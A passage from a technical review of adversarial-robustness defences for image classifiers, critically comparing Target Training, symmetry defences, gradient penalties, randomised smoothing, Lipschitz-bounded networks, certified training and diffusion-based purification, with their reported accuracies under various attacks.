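The 2020 version supports this. In that version, the network ended at the 20 outputs, and Lindqvist summed the pairs outside it. Accuracy was 84.2% under CW-ℓ∞ and 76.3% under PGD, the same as under the later adaptive attack. When the summing layer was part of the network, the ordinary attacks reduced accuracy to 21.3% and 7.1%, respectively.

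Lindqvist concludes that Target Training works against attacks that minimise the change, except in the ℓ∞ norm. However, the choice of output made the difference, and the norm probably doesn't matter. CW-ℓ∞ left 84.2% accuracy when it used the 20 outputs. When it used the summed output, Target Training was slightly less accurate than no defence, which fits the calculation of the loss. ART's version of CW-ℓ∞ searches within a fixed budget, but it did so in both cases, so the budget doesn't explain the attack's success.

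Lindqvist attributes the PGD result to the small size of the network. But adversarial training scored 76.2% using the same network with ten outputs, so size alone cannot be the reason.

That 76.2% is hard to believe. The adversarially trained network's clean accuracy was 76.9%, so PGD lowered it by less than a point, whereas a seven-step attack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' much larger network by about 37 points. The 2020 version reports that the PGD-trained network had 41.5% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255, compared with 40.4% for the undefended network. A network that resisted all changes of up to 8/255 on three quarters of the images would have done far better. One possible cause is a mismatch of pixel scales, since the PGD budget of 8 is meant for pixel values up to 255 and the FGSM budgets are meant for values up to 1.

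FGSM is the only ART attack where the choice of output made no difference, probably because the networks had learned to recognise its pattern. In the 2020 version, the adversarially trained baseline scored 71.8% against FGSM at the very large budget of 0.3 used in its training, 42.1% at 0.01, and 1.2% against PGD. This looks like catastrophic overfitting. Target Training on FGSM examples had the same problem, scoring 72.1%, 40.8% and 17.2% in the same three tests.

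Transferred attacks give another reason to doubt the accuracies measured under direct attack. In the 2020 version, CW-ℓ2 examples made on an undefended network cut Target Training's accuracy to 69.9%, while attacking the defended network directly left 85.6%. An attacker with full access can always use the transferred examples, so the direct attack must have missed some examples that fool the network. The 2021 paper reports 84.7% for the same transfer, which removes this discrepancy. However, transferred PGD examples left 10.8%, while the attack on the 20 outputs left 76.3%.

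Lindqvist takes it as a good sign that accuracy rose from 85.6% to 86.2% when CW-ℓ2 ran for 100,000 iterations instead of 1,000. A longer search finds a smaller change that swaps the two labels, leaving the image closer to the original, but swapping those labels does not defeat the defence.

### An outside test of paired labels

Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of Target Training, but there is one of DUCAT, a defence with the same output design. DUCAT, introduced in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), also pairs every class with a "dummy" class and converts dummy predictions back at test time. It trains on adversarial examples and directs them mainly to the dummy classes. It divides each label between the two classes in a pair because Wang and colleagues found that giving clean and adversarial images entirely separate labels can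 make a network overfit to the training attack. Target Training gives them entirely separate labels when it uses adversarial examples.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, explain why ordinary attacks overestimate such defences. AutoAttack aims for

z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i < 0

where z_i is the raw score of label i. Raising the score of the paired label y + k is enough to achieve this, but the defence then converts the prediction back to y. A real misclassification requires

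max(z_y, z_{y+k}) − max_{i∉{y, y+k}} z_i < 0

so that some third label beats both members of the pair. Their attack lowers both scores together and gives more weight to whichever is higher at the time. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it cut the accuracy of one version of DUCAT from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52%. Another version fell from 50.18% to 39.83%.

Yu and colleagues show that a standard attack can give badly wrong results on paired labels even when it runs for thousands of steps, and that changing only the attack's objective corrects this. They did not test Target Training.

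Lindqvist also suggests that adversarial training itself may work by steering attacks towards harmless points, as Target Training is meant to. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Carlini and colleagues still found the adversarially trained network more robust when they used an exact solver, which does not follow gradients and so cannot be steered.

### Flipping and inverting images

The symmetry defence transforms the image without changing the labels. Networks often classify a photograph and its mirror image differently, even though they are usually trained on both. Lindqvist reasons that a perturbation computed for one version may therefore not fool the network on the other.

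Flipping each image horizontally before classifying it is enough against an attacker who does not know about the defence. An alternative is to invert the brightness, replacing each pixel value p with 1 − p, and use a second network trained on inverted images. Neither works against an attacker who knows about it, because the attacker can cancel the defence by applying the same transformation to the finished adversarial image.

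For that case, Lindqvist trains one network on original and inverted images, with random flips, and classifies four versions of each input: unchanged, flipped, inverted, and both. If two of the labels agree, the system returns that label. If an attacker applies any of these transformations beforehand, the system still classifies the same four versions, only in a different order, so the attacker cannot cancel them all.

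The table gives accuracy on ImageNet under ℓ∞ attacks. In the last column, the attacker could transform the image before attacking it, and the figure is the lowest of the four results.

| Attack | Budget | Undefended | Flip, attacker unaware | Four versions, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.26% | 77.15% | 78.30% |
| PGD | 4/255 | 0.00% | 74.27% | 70.68% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.00% | 73.24% | 69.08% |
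| PGD | 16/255 | 0.00% | 70.13% | 65.16% |
| Square Attack | 12.75/255 | 4.9% | 47.5% | 47.7% |

The "aware" attacker in the table makes little use of its knowledge of the defence, because PGD still computes the perturbation for a single version of the image, and the other three can outvote that one. The result therefore measures how well a perturbation computed for one version transfers to the others.

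All the PGD attacks also aim at a wrong class chosen at random. Lindqvist had already found such attacks weak in the Target Training experiments, where PGD left an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 44.9% accuracy when it had a random target and 10.9% when any wrong class would do. On ImageNet, random targets were enough to reduce the undefended network to zero. But a perturbation that pushes an image towards one arbitrary class out of 999 may carry over to the other versions less well than one that pushes it towards the most similar class. Square Attack, the only untargeted attack in these experiments, did the most damage, with a smaller budget than the strongest PGD attack and no access to gradients. (Lindqvist ran it on only 1,000 images.)

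One experiment did attack all four versions together, by maximising

L(x + δ) + L(flip(x + δ)) + L(invert(x + δ)) + L(flip and invert(x + δ))

With a budget of 16/255, this attack left 75.55% accuracy, about ten points more than ordinary PGD did. Lindqvist argues that the defence has beaten the attack because the network's conflicting outputs for the four versions mislead it. But an attacker who knew about the defence could use the examples made with ordinary PGD instead, so the defence's accuracy at this budget is at most about 65%.

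The explanation is also doubtful. Flipping and inverting are simple operations with exact gradients, and an attacker can average over four known transformations more easily than over the random ones that evaluators routinely handle. If the outputs conflict, the attacker has to find a change that raises several losses at once. That may be harder, but the gradients are still correct. This network had no robust training, and PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.00% on a single version. It would be surprising if a working joint attack with the same budget left its accuracy less than three points below its clean accuracy.

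A mistake in the attack is a more likely reason. Lindqvist describes the PGD attacks as targeted and this one as maximising the losses. If the losses were computed for a random target class, maximising them would push the image away from a wrong answer and barely affect accuracy. It is unclear from the description whether this happened. One could check by rerunning the attack twice, once with the correct label in all four terms and once minimising the loss for a single wrong target shared by all four.

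All of these results are Lindqvist's own, as are those for XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the scores of many decision trees. *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Lindqvist, 2023) reports up to 100% accuracy on adversarial inputs that ordinary and robust models always got wrong, provided the attacker did not know about the defence. Several of the attacks minimise the change to the input, so their examples lie just across a decision boundary and a further transformation can easily move them back. One of these attacks computes the smallest adversarial change exactly, yet it mostly failed to fool models trained on original and inverted data, even when its examples were not inverted afterwards. An exact method should not fail like this, so rounding at the boundary or a fault in the test seems a more likely explanation than robustness.

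### Fitting an attack without training on it

Target Training has a large attack gap even when its training includes no adversarial examples. If we take CW-ℓ∞ on the 20 outputs as the developer's attack and the same method on the summed output as the stronger one, accuracy falls from 84.2% to 21.3%, a gap of 62.9 points. The gap arises because Target Training was designed on the assumption that the attacker will stop once the leading label changes, even if the new label stands for the same class.

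The symmetry defence assumes that the attacker computes a perturbation for one version of the image. Its attack gap is unknown without a working joint attack. However, comparing 75.55% with 65.16% already shows that the paper's best-informed attack was not its strongest.

Adversarial training can also overfit to a particular attack, but the network usually keeps some robustness when the attack changes. DUCAT kept 29.52% accuracy after Yu and colleagues corrected the objective. Target Training with duplicates did no better than the undefended network under CW-ℓ∞ on the summed output.

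## Gradient penalties and certified robustness

Target Training and the symmetry defence both depend on an assumption about how the attacker searches. A trainer can avoid relying on such an assumption by making the network less sensitive to its input in every direction, either by penalising the gradient of the loss with respect to the input or by using layers that limit the network's sensitivity by design. Neither method needs adversarial examples, but the gradient penalty is so similar to FGSM training that it is hard to say whether using it counts as training on them.

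### From FGSM to a gradient penalty

For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇L(x)

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each entry of δ lies between −ε and ε. The loss rises most when every entry has size ε and the same sign as the matching entry of the gradient. The worst loss, to first order, is therefore

L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. For example, with three pixel values, a gradient of (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and raises the loss by 0.35. This is the FGSM perturbation, but a trainer can calculate the 0.35 from the clean image alone and add it to the training loss.

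*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves the general version. Training against attacks limited in ℓ2 corresponds to penalising the gradient's ℓ2 length, a 1991 method called double backpropagation. Training on equal parts clean and FGSM images corresponds to the ℓ1 penalty above with half the weight.

The two methods are also the ends of a continuous range. Consider the training loss

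L(x) + (ε/h) · [ L(x + h · sign(∇L(x))) − L(x) ]

With h = ε, this expression is the loss on the FGSM example, so minimising it is FGSM training. As h approaches zero, the expression becomes the gradient penalty. If h is a hundredth of ε, training still runs the network on FGSM examples, but with a hundredth of the budget. Whether that counts as exposure depends on the definition.

Some methods are hard to classify for the opposite reason. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, replace the adversarial loss with an upper bound that looks like a penalty:

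L(x) + Δ · (p − y) + ¼‖Δ‖²

Δ is the change in the network's raw scores under the perturbation δ, p is its predicted probabilities on the clean image, and y is the one-hot label. To first order, the middle term equals δ · ∇L(x). But the trainer still has to run an attack to find δ, so this is adversarial training with a different loss.

### Flat at the image and steep nearby

The gradient penalty and FGSM training agree only while the loss is close to a straight line, and they fail in different ways when it bends. The next table compares two invented loss curves. Here t is the distance moved in the attack direction and the budget is 8, both in units of 1/255. The first curve has the hump that makes FGSM training fail. The second is almost flat at the image and then rises.

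| Loss at distance t | Loss plus gradient penalty | Loss at the FGSM point | Worst loss in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.3t(8 − t) | 19.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 + 0.08t² | 0.1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

On the second curve, the slope at t = 0 is zero, so the penalty is zero. The network gives the correct class a probability of 90% at the image, 25% at t = 4 and 0.5% at t = 8. A network trained with the penalty can reach a low training loss by flattening the surface at each training image and leaving it steep a short distance away. It then fits the penalty in the same way a catastrophically overfitted network fits its attack. FGSM training would detect this curve, provided the slope was not exactly zero, and the gradient penalty would detect the hump.

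Networks can also shrink the penalty by becoming more confident. The loss gradient is Jᵀ(p − y), where the Jacobian J lists how fast each raw score changes with each pixel value. If the network is nearly certain of the right answer, p − y is close to zero and the gradient is tiny, even if J is large. Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by 10 in raw score, and the lead falls by 3 for every 1/255 the pixels move. The penalty for a budget of 8/255 is then about 0.001, but the label changes after a movement of only 3.3/255.

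A Jacobian penalty closes this loophole by acting on J directly, but it cannot be arbitrarily strong, because a network whose Jacobian is zero everywhere ignores its input. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), which adds a Jacobian penalty to PGD training, shows that classifiers with zero Jacobians perform worse.

A curvature penalty acts on the second derivative, so it would penalise the second curve in the table. It would not penalise 0.1 + 0.00125t⁴, which has zero slope and zero curvature at the image but still reaches 5.2 at t = 8. If the trainer penalises more derivatives but measures them only at the training images, a curve can still rise in the same way through a higher derivative that isn't penalised.

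### Penalties under strong attacks

The best evidence for gradient penalties comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on clean ImageNet images with an ℓ1 gradient penalty, and compared it with the same architecture trained on three-step PGD examples at 4/255. Both started from a classifier already trained on clean images. The penalty's weight was 1.5 times what the first-order formula gives.

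| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Three-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training in 63% of the time per batch. Its disadvantage grows from 0.4 points at the smallest budget to 4.5 at the largest, which is what one would expect of a method that only controls the slope at the image. (The gap at the smaller budgets might be wider if PGD training had also used those budgets.)

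Gradient masking does not seem to explain the result. AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients, and doubling the number of steps in the other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points. Examples transferred from the PGD-trained network reduced accuracy to 63.59%, while a direct PGD attack on the network being tested reduced it to 54%. If that network's gradients were misleading, the transferred examples would probably have lowered accuracy more than the direct attack.

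*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reports robustness competitive with adversarial training on ImageNet, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues say that no gradient penalty before theirs was competitive there. They attribute the earlier shortfall to the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero, and gradient descent cannot reliably reduce a penalty that depends on that slope. To test this, they replaced ReLU in a ResNet-50 with GeLU, a similar but smooth function. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 6.82% to 30.00% with the gradient penalty, but only from 31.60% to 32.64% with PGD training.

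On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, training with the gradient penalty gave 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.05% for PGD training. The PGD baseline is weak, since PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% in Pan and Yao's benchmark with a network of similar size.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also looked for the blind spot in the second loss curve. On clean validation images, the Swin Transformer trained with the penalty and the one trained with PGD had the same average gradient length (0.31) and almost the same curvature relative to it (2.15 and 2.17). But along the attack direction, the slope and curvature rose faster with distance from the image in the network trained with the penalty. The researchers suggest that this network may have overfitted to the clean examples. If so, the overfitting is mild, because a network that was flat only at its training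 images would have almost no robust accuracy. A smooth activation function probably also helps by limiting how abruptly the slope can change.

The gradient penalty avoided catastrophic overfitting. The same kind of network trained with FGSM and random starts had collapsed by epoch 57, when it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Even just before it collapsed, it was 0.8 points less robust to PGD than the network trained with the penalty.

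Defences trained without adversarial examples can still show a gap between training and test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a "striking discrepancy" between gradient norms on the two sets. They suggest that away from the training set, a network's gradients may revert to what they were like before training. They also observed that continuing to train after the loss had reached its minimum could improve test accuracy while badly damaging robustness.

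Curvature penalties are now mostly used together with adversarial examples. The benchmark results for gradient alignment and ELLE, for example, come from networks also trained on FGSM examples. Local linearity regularisation uses its penalty to reduce the number of PGD steps, but does not eliminate them.

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, use neither an attack nor the input gradient. A ReLU network is exactly linear wherever the same units stay active. For each layer, they take the change ReLU makes to its values and pass it through the remaining layers without their activations. This gives a direction in which the scores are likely to be sensitive. A penalty then discourages the predicted class from changing when the scores move in that direction.

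They tested the method on MNIST with AutoAttack. The ℓ2 budgets in the table are fractions of the image's ℓ2 norm, and the PGD networks were trained with a budget of 0.075.

| Budget | Undefended | Johnson and Rim's penalty | Three-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| ℓ2, 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| ℓ2, 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |
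| ℓ∞, 0.150 | 0.00% | 12.57% | 38.42% | 47.76% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their penalty matches PGD training at small budgets. But at a budget of 0.020, even the undefended network loses less than a percentage point of accuracy, so the defences have little room to differ. At larger budgets, which are more informative, the penalty helps a great deal but falls well short of PGD training, as in the ImageNet experiment.

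### Random noise and smoothing

Training on random noise is an older defence that doesn't require choosing an attack. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat, 2017) argues that adversarial training strengthens a network in only a few directions, usually one per image, and leaves it easy to fool in the others, while Gaussian noise, drawn afresh for each image, covers many directions. The paper's defence combines this noise with an activation function that has an upper limit.

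Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt this defence from its description and fooled it on every image with an existing attack. The defence raised the average ℓ2 change they needed from 2.04 to 2.58 on MNIST and from 0.56 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10, and they note that adversarial training raises it much more. Because the noise mostly cancels out, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' control experiment, the term δ · ∇L averages to zero and training does almost nothing to reduce the slope.

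Randomised smoothing makes better use of the noise by adding it at test time as well. The system makes many noisy copies of the input, classifies each with an ordinary network (the base classifier), and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the base classifier gives the winning label with probability p > ½, no change of ℓ2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

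can alter the result. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the noise falls.

The formula comes from considering the worst possible base classifier that returns the winning label on a share p of the noisy copies. This classifier makes all its mistakes on the far side of a flat boundary, which lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the image in the direction the attacker moves. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. If the attacker moves the image by 0.3 towards the boundary, the share of copies with the winning label falls from 90% to about 75%. At 0.64 it reaches 50%, and the label may change. Any other base classifier with the same p is at least as hard to fool, so the guarantee does not depend on how the attacker finds the perturbation.

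The system has to estimate p from a finite number of votes. At 99.9% confidence, 100 unanimous votes give a lower bound of 0.933 on p, and so a radius of 0.75 when σ = 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous votes the radius rises to 1.91, but each vote requires a run of the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, name this computation and the probabilistic guarantee as the method's main drawbacks.

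The formula works for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier is accurate on noisy images, so training on noise matters. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for an earlier method that uses uniform noise and gives guarantees in ℓ1. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, that method certified 69.8% of images when the base classifier was trained on noisy images, but only 10.2%, about the same as guessing, when it was trained on clean ones.

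The same paper reports 86.1% for its own method, and 81.0% at a radius of 3.0, where the earlier method had 29.2%. Such a large improvement should be treated with caution, because the method calculates the effect of noise using a local linear approximation of the network. Unless the calculation also bounds the approximation's error, the network could be steep just outside the region where the approximation holds, as with a gradient penalty, and the certificate would be wrong.

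A diffusion model can also remove the noise before classification, so that the vote can use predictions from a classifier trained on clean images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) retrained the classifier to tolerate the errors that remain after denoising. The retrained classifier's certified accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.25 was 92.0%, compared with 89.8% for the best baseline.

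### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A Lipschitz bound limits the slope everywhere, including between the training images. A network has Lipschitz constant K in ℓ2 if moving the input by a distance r never moves its vector of raw scores by more than Kr. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most √2·Kr, which happens when one falls and the other rises equally. So if the top score leads the next by a margin M, the label cannot change within a radius of

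M / (√2·K)

With K = 1 and scores of 1.2 and 0.7, the radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. This guarantee requires only a single run of the network, without noise or voting.

It is hard to find a K small enough to be useful. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid bound, but ten layers that can each double a distance give K = 1,024, and the radius shrinks to almost zero. Designers therefore build each layer so that it cannot increase distances. They usually keep its weight matrix orthogonal, so that it can rotate or reflect its input but never stretch it. A penalty can push the weights towards orthogonality, a formula can convert unrestricted parameters into orthogonal matrices, or the optimiser can take only steps that preserve orthogonality.

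The network still has to learn large margins. Brau and colleagues describe a loss that does this for a chosen radius ε:

max(0, √2·Kε − M)

Here M is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, so the loss is zero once the network classifies the image correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The trainer computes this loss from clean images. Unlike a gradient penalty, the loss cannot reach zero on a network that is flat at the image but steep nearby, because K limits the slope everywhere.

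This restricts what the network can learn. Johnson and Rim point out that the layers rarely all stretch the same direction by their maximum, so the product of these maximums overstates the network's true sensitivity, and the network loses flexibility as a result. Standard attention, the central operation in transformers, has no Lipschitz bound. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

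*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best recent figures for this approach, using networks with up to two billion parameters. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share of test images for which the network's classification is correct and guaranteed not to change within the stated ℓ2 radius.

| Parameters | Generated training images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
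|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

On ImageNet, their largest network certified 41.2% of images at 36/255. A separate version trained for a radius of 1 certified 22.4% there.

When Hu and colleagues made the networks still larger without adding data, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. They call this robust overfitting and attribute it to the small training set. Adding generated images to the training set eliminated it, as it does in adversarial training. These networks were trained without adversarial examples, so the result is direct evidence that leaving them out doesn't prevent overfitting. The evidence would be stronger with certified accuracy on the training images,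 since a larger network may also lose margin as it gains clean accuracy. If certified accuracy kept rising on the training set while falling on the test set, that would confirm overfitting.

### What a certificate leaves open

True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy, the lower bound, and accuracy under attack, the upper bound. Certified accuracy can underestimate robust accuracy because a certificate may fail to cover a safe image. The attack gap can therefore be no larger than the difference between the two bounds.

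The difference can be very small. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists results for methods that certify ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10, including interval bound propagation (IBP) and SABR.

| Method | Budget | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Largest possible attack gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% | 0.1 points |
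| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% | 0.4 points |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.5% | 65.8% | 62.6% | 3.2 points |

IBP, which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains in detail, replaces each pixel value with a range and calculates the range of every later value in the network. Training minimises the worst loss that the final ranges allow. This overestimates the true worst loss, which PGD training underestimates. For example, if an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and two units both copy it, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic puts it anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate through the layers, so the network is trained against perturbations that cannot occur.

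SABR reduces this problem by first attacking the image and then calculating ranges only for a small box around the resulting adversarial example, as *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) describes it. The box doesn't cover the whole budget, so the training loss guarantees nothing, and a separate verifier has to certify the finished network. At 8/255, SABR certified the same share of images as IBP, and its accuracy on clean images was 3.1 points higher. More recent work also uses adversarial training in certified training. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains its networks with adversarial distillation and verifies them afterwards. The guarantee comes from the verification, so using adversarial examples in training does not weaken it.

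Certified accuracy is much lower than the accuracy that adversarial training achieves under attack. IBP and SABR certify 35.3% at 8/255, about half of the 72.03% that the best adversarially trained network in Huang and colleagues' comparison kept under AutoAttack. That network had 50 million generated images and a newer design, but adversarial training reached 55.27% even without generated data. AutoAttack may miss some adversarial examples, but the true figure for the 72.03% network would fall to 35.3% only if AutoAttack missed them on about half of the images that the network seems to classify robustly.

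A certificate also covers only its own norm and radius. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 guarantees protection against ℓ∞ changes of only about 0.65/255, because an ℓ∞ attacker can alter all 3,072 values at once. The network with block reflector layers certified 70.6% of test images at that ℓ2 radius, but its accuracy was 21.0% under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. Its threat gap is therefore large even though its certificates are correct.

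Finally, a certificate guarantees that the label will not change within a certified radius, not that the label is correct. As Brau and colleagues point out, a network that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout that radius. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, but someone using the system on a new image sees the certificate without knowing whether the label is correct.

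## Removing perturbations with generative models

Purification aims for broader protection than a certificate gives, but offers no guarantee. It cleans the input with a generative model trained only on normal images, which should be able to move an altered image back towards them however the attacker changed it. Among defences trained without adversarial examples, purification is the one researchers most often credit with handling unseen attacks.

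### MagNet and Defense-GAN

*MagNet* (2017) uses autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an image and reconstruct it. The defence rejects inputs that look too unlike normal images and replaces the others with their reconstructions. Its detectors are trained without adversarial examples, and the paper concludes that MagNet "generalizes well" because it is independent of any process for generating them. Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet with perturbations only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended network. They also broke APE-GAN, a similar defence, on every image using an unmodified existing attack.

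Defense-GAN (2018) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. For each input x, the defence searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and classifies G(z) instead of x. The classifier therefore receives only images that the generator can produce, which should exclude adversarial ones. Athalye and colleagues found that the generator could produce adversarial images too, but their practical attack succeeded on only 45% of MNIST digits, which made Defense-GAN the one defence they broke only partly.

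Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, ran the same kind of search with StyleGAN2, a much stronger GAN, to protect a classifier that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces. The defence still failed, with accuracy falling from 97.76% on clean images to 10.80% under attack.

### How DiffPure works

Nie and colleagues proposed using a diffusion model instead. Their defence, DiffPure, has three steps:

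1. Add random noise to the image, up to a chosen time t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (pure noise).
2. Run the diffusion model in reverse from t* to 0, removing a little noise at each step.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.

The first step computes

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

where n is standard Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. At t* = 0.1, their setting for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the usual noise schedule gives an α of about 0.90. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A change of 8/255 is about 0.06 on that scale, so at each pixel the noise is typically about five times as large as the perturbation.

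Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together, but at this noise level they can still be far apart. The noise is spread over 3,072 directions, while the perturbation lies along one. If the attacker changes every value by the full budget, the perturbation's length is about ten times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. The noisy image therefore still contains a clear trace of the perturbation, and the defence depends on the diffusion model not reproducing it. Nie and colleagues also bound the distance between the purified and clean images, but Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBM* that this bound is always larger than the perturbation itself.

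The table gives the original CIFAR-10 results, with budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ2. The spatial attack shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ training | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| ℓ2 training | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Spatial training | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Perceptual training | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
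| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

On these figures, DiffPure resisted each attack better than a network trained specifically against it. Much of this resistance seemed to come from randomness. In a test with another classifier, making the reverse process deterministic cut accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from 70.64% to 39.86%. Nie and colleagues suggest that randomness makes the defence harder to attack. The randomness could also have masked the gradients.

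### Attacks with better gradients

An attack on DiffPure needs the gradient of the loss through the whole reverse process, which may take a hundred steps. Storing every step takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recomputes the steps by solving a second equation. The resulting gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how well a numerical solver handles the equation.

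In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced DiffPure's denoising process with a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that they could differentiate through it directly. They ran PGD with this gradient, averaged over 20 random purifications at each attack step. DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the gradient was computed with the adjoint method.

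Evaluations of other purification defences had used BPDA, a cruder approximation that runs the real purifier but computes the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. GDMP, a variant of DiffPure that guides the purified image to stay close to the input, had 75.59% accuracy under BPDA and 24.06% under Lee and Kim's attack. DISCO, which does not use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero.

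BPDA also did not reveal the effect of GDMP's guidance. Accuracy under BPDA was about 75% with or without guidance, but under the better attack the unguided version had 38.44% accuracy, well above the guided one. A likely reason is that guidance keeps the purified image close to the adversarial input, which preserves some of the perturbation.

Li and colleagues then computed the full gradient by storing only some steps and recalculating the rest. They ran 200 attack steps with 20 purifications each, which takes 400,000 runs of the diffusion model for one image. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) also used full gradients, with ten purifications per step. The table shows DiffPure's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under different attacks, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

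| How the attack computes the gradient | DiffPure's robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| Adjoint method (original evaluation) | 71.29% |
| Surrogate | 51.13% |
| Full gradient, 20 purifications per step | 45.83% |
| Full gradient, 10 purifications per step | 44.53% |

DiffPure therefore has an attack gap of about 25 points, although neither the diffusion model nor the classifier was trained on an attack. Doubling the number of attack steps or purifications made almost no further difference, so the attack seems close to its limit. Most of the apparent benefit of randomness also disappeared when Li and colleagues used full gradients. They measured 45.83% for the random reverse process and 41.21% for a deterministic one.

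Nie and colleagues had reported that purifying images before giving them to an adversarially trained classifier made the classifier more robust. Using the better attack, Lee and Kim found that purification lowered one such classifier's accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

Some later work still uses the weaker gradients. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses the surrogate in all its experiments, citing Lee and Kim's finding that it is a stronger test than the adjoint method. However, DiffPure's accuracy was about five points higher with the surrogate than with the full gradient.

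### Repeated purification

A randomised defence can classify the same image correctly once and wrongly the next time. Most evaluations had purified the final adversarial image only once. If an adversarial image fools the system on 20% of purifications, a single test will usually count it as a failed attack, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If the system instead purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote, the chance of a wrong answer is below 1%.

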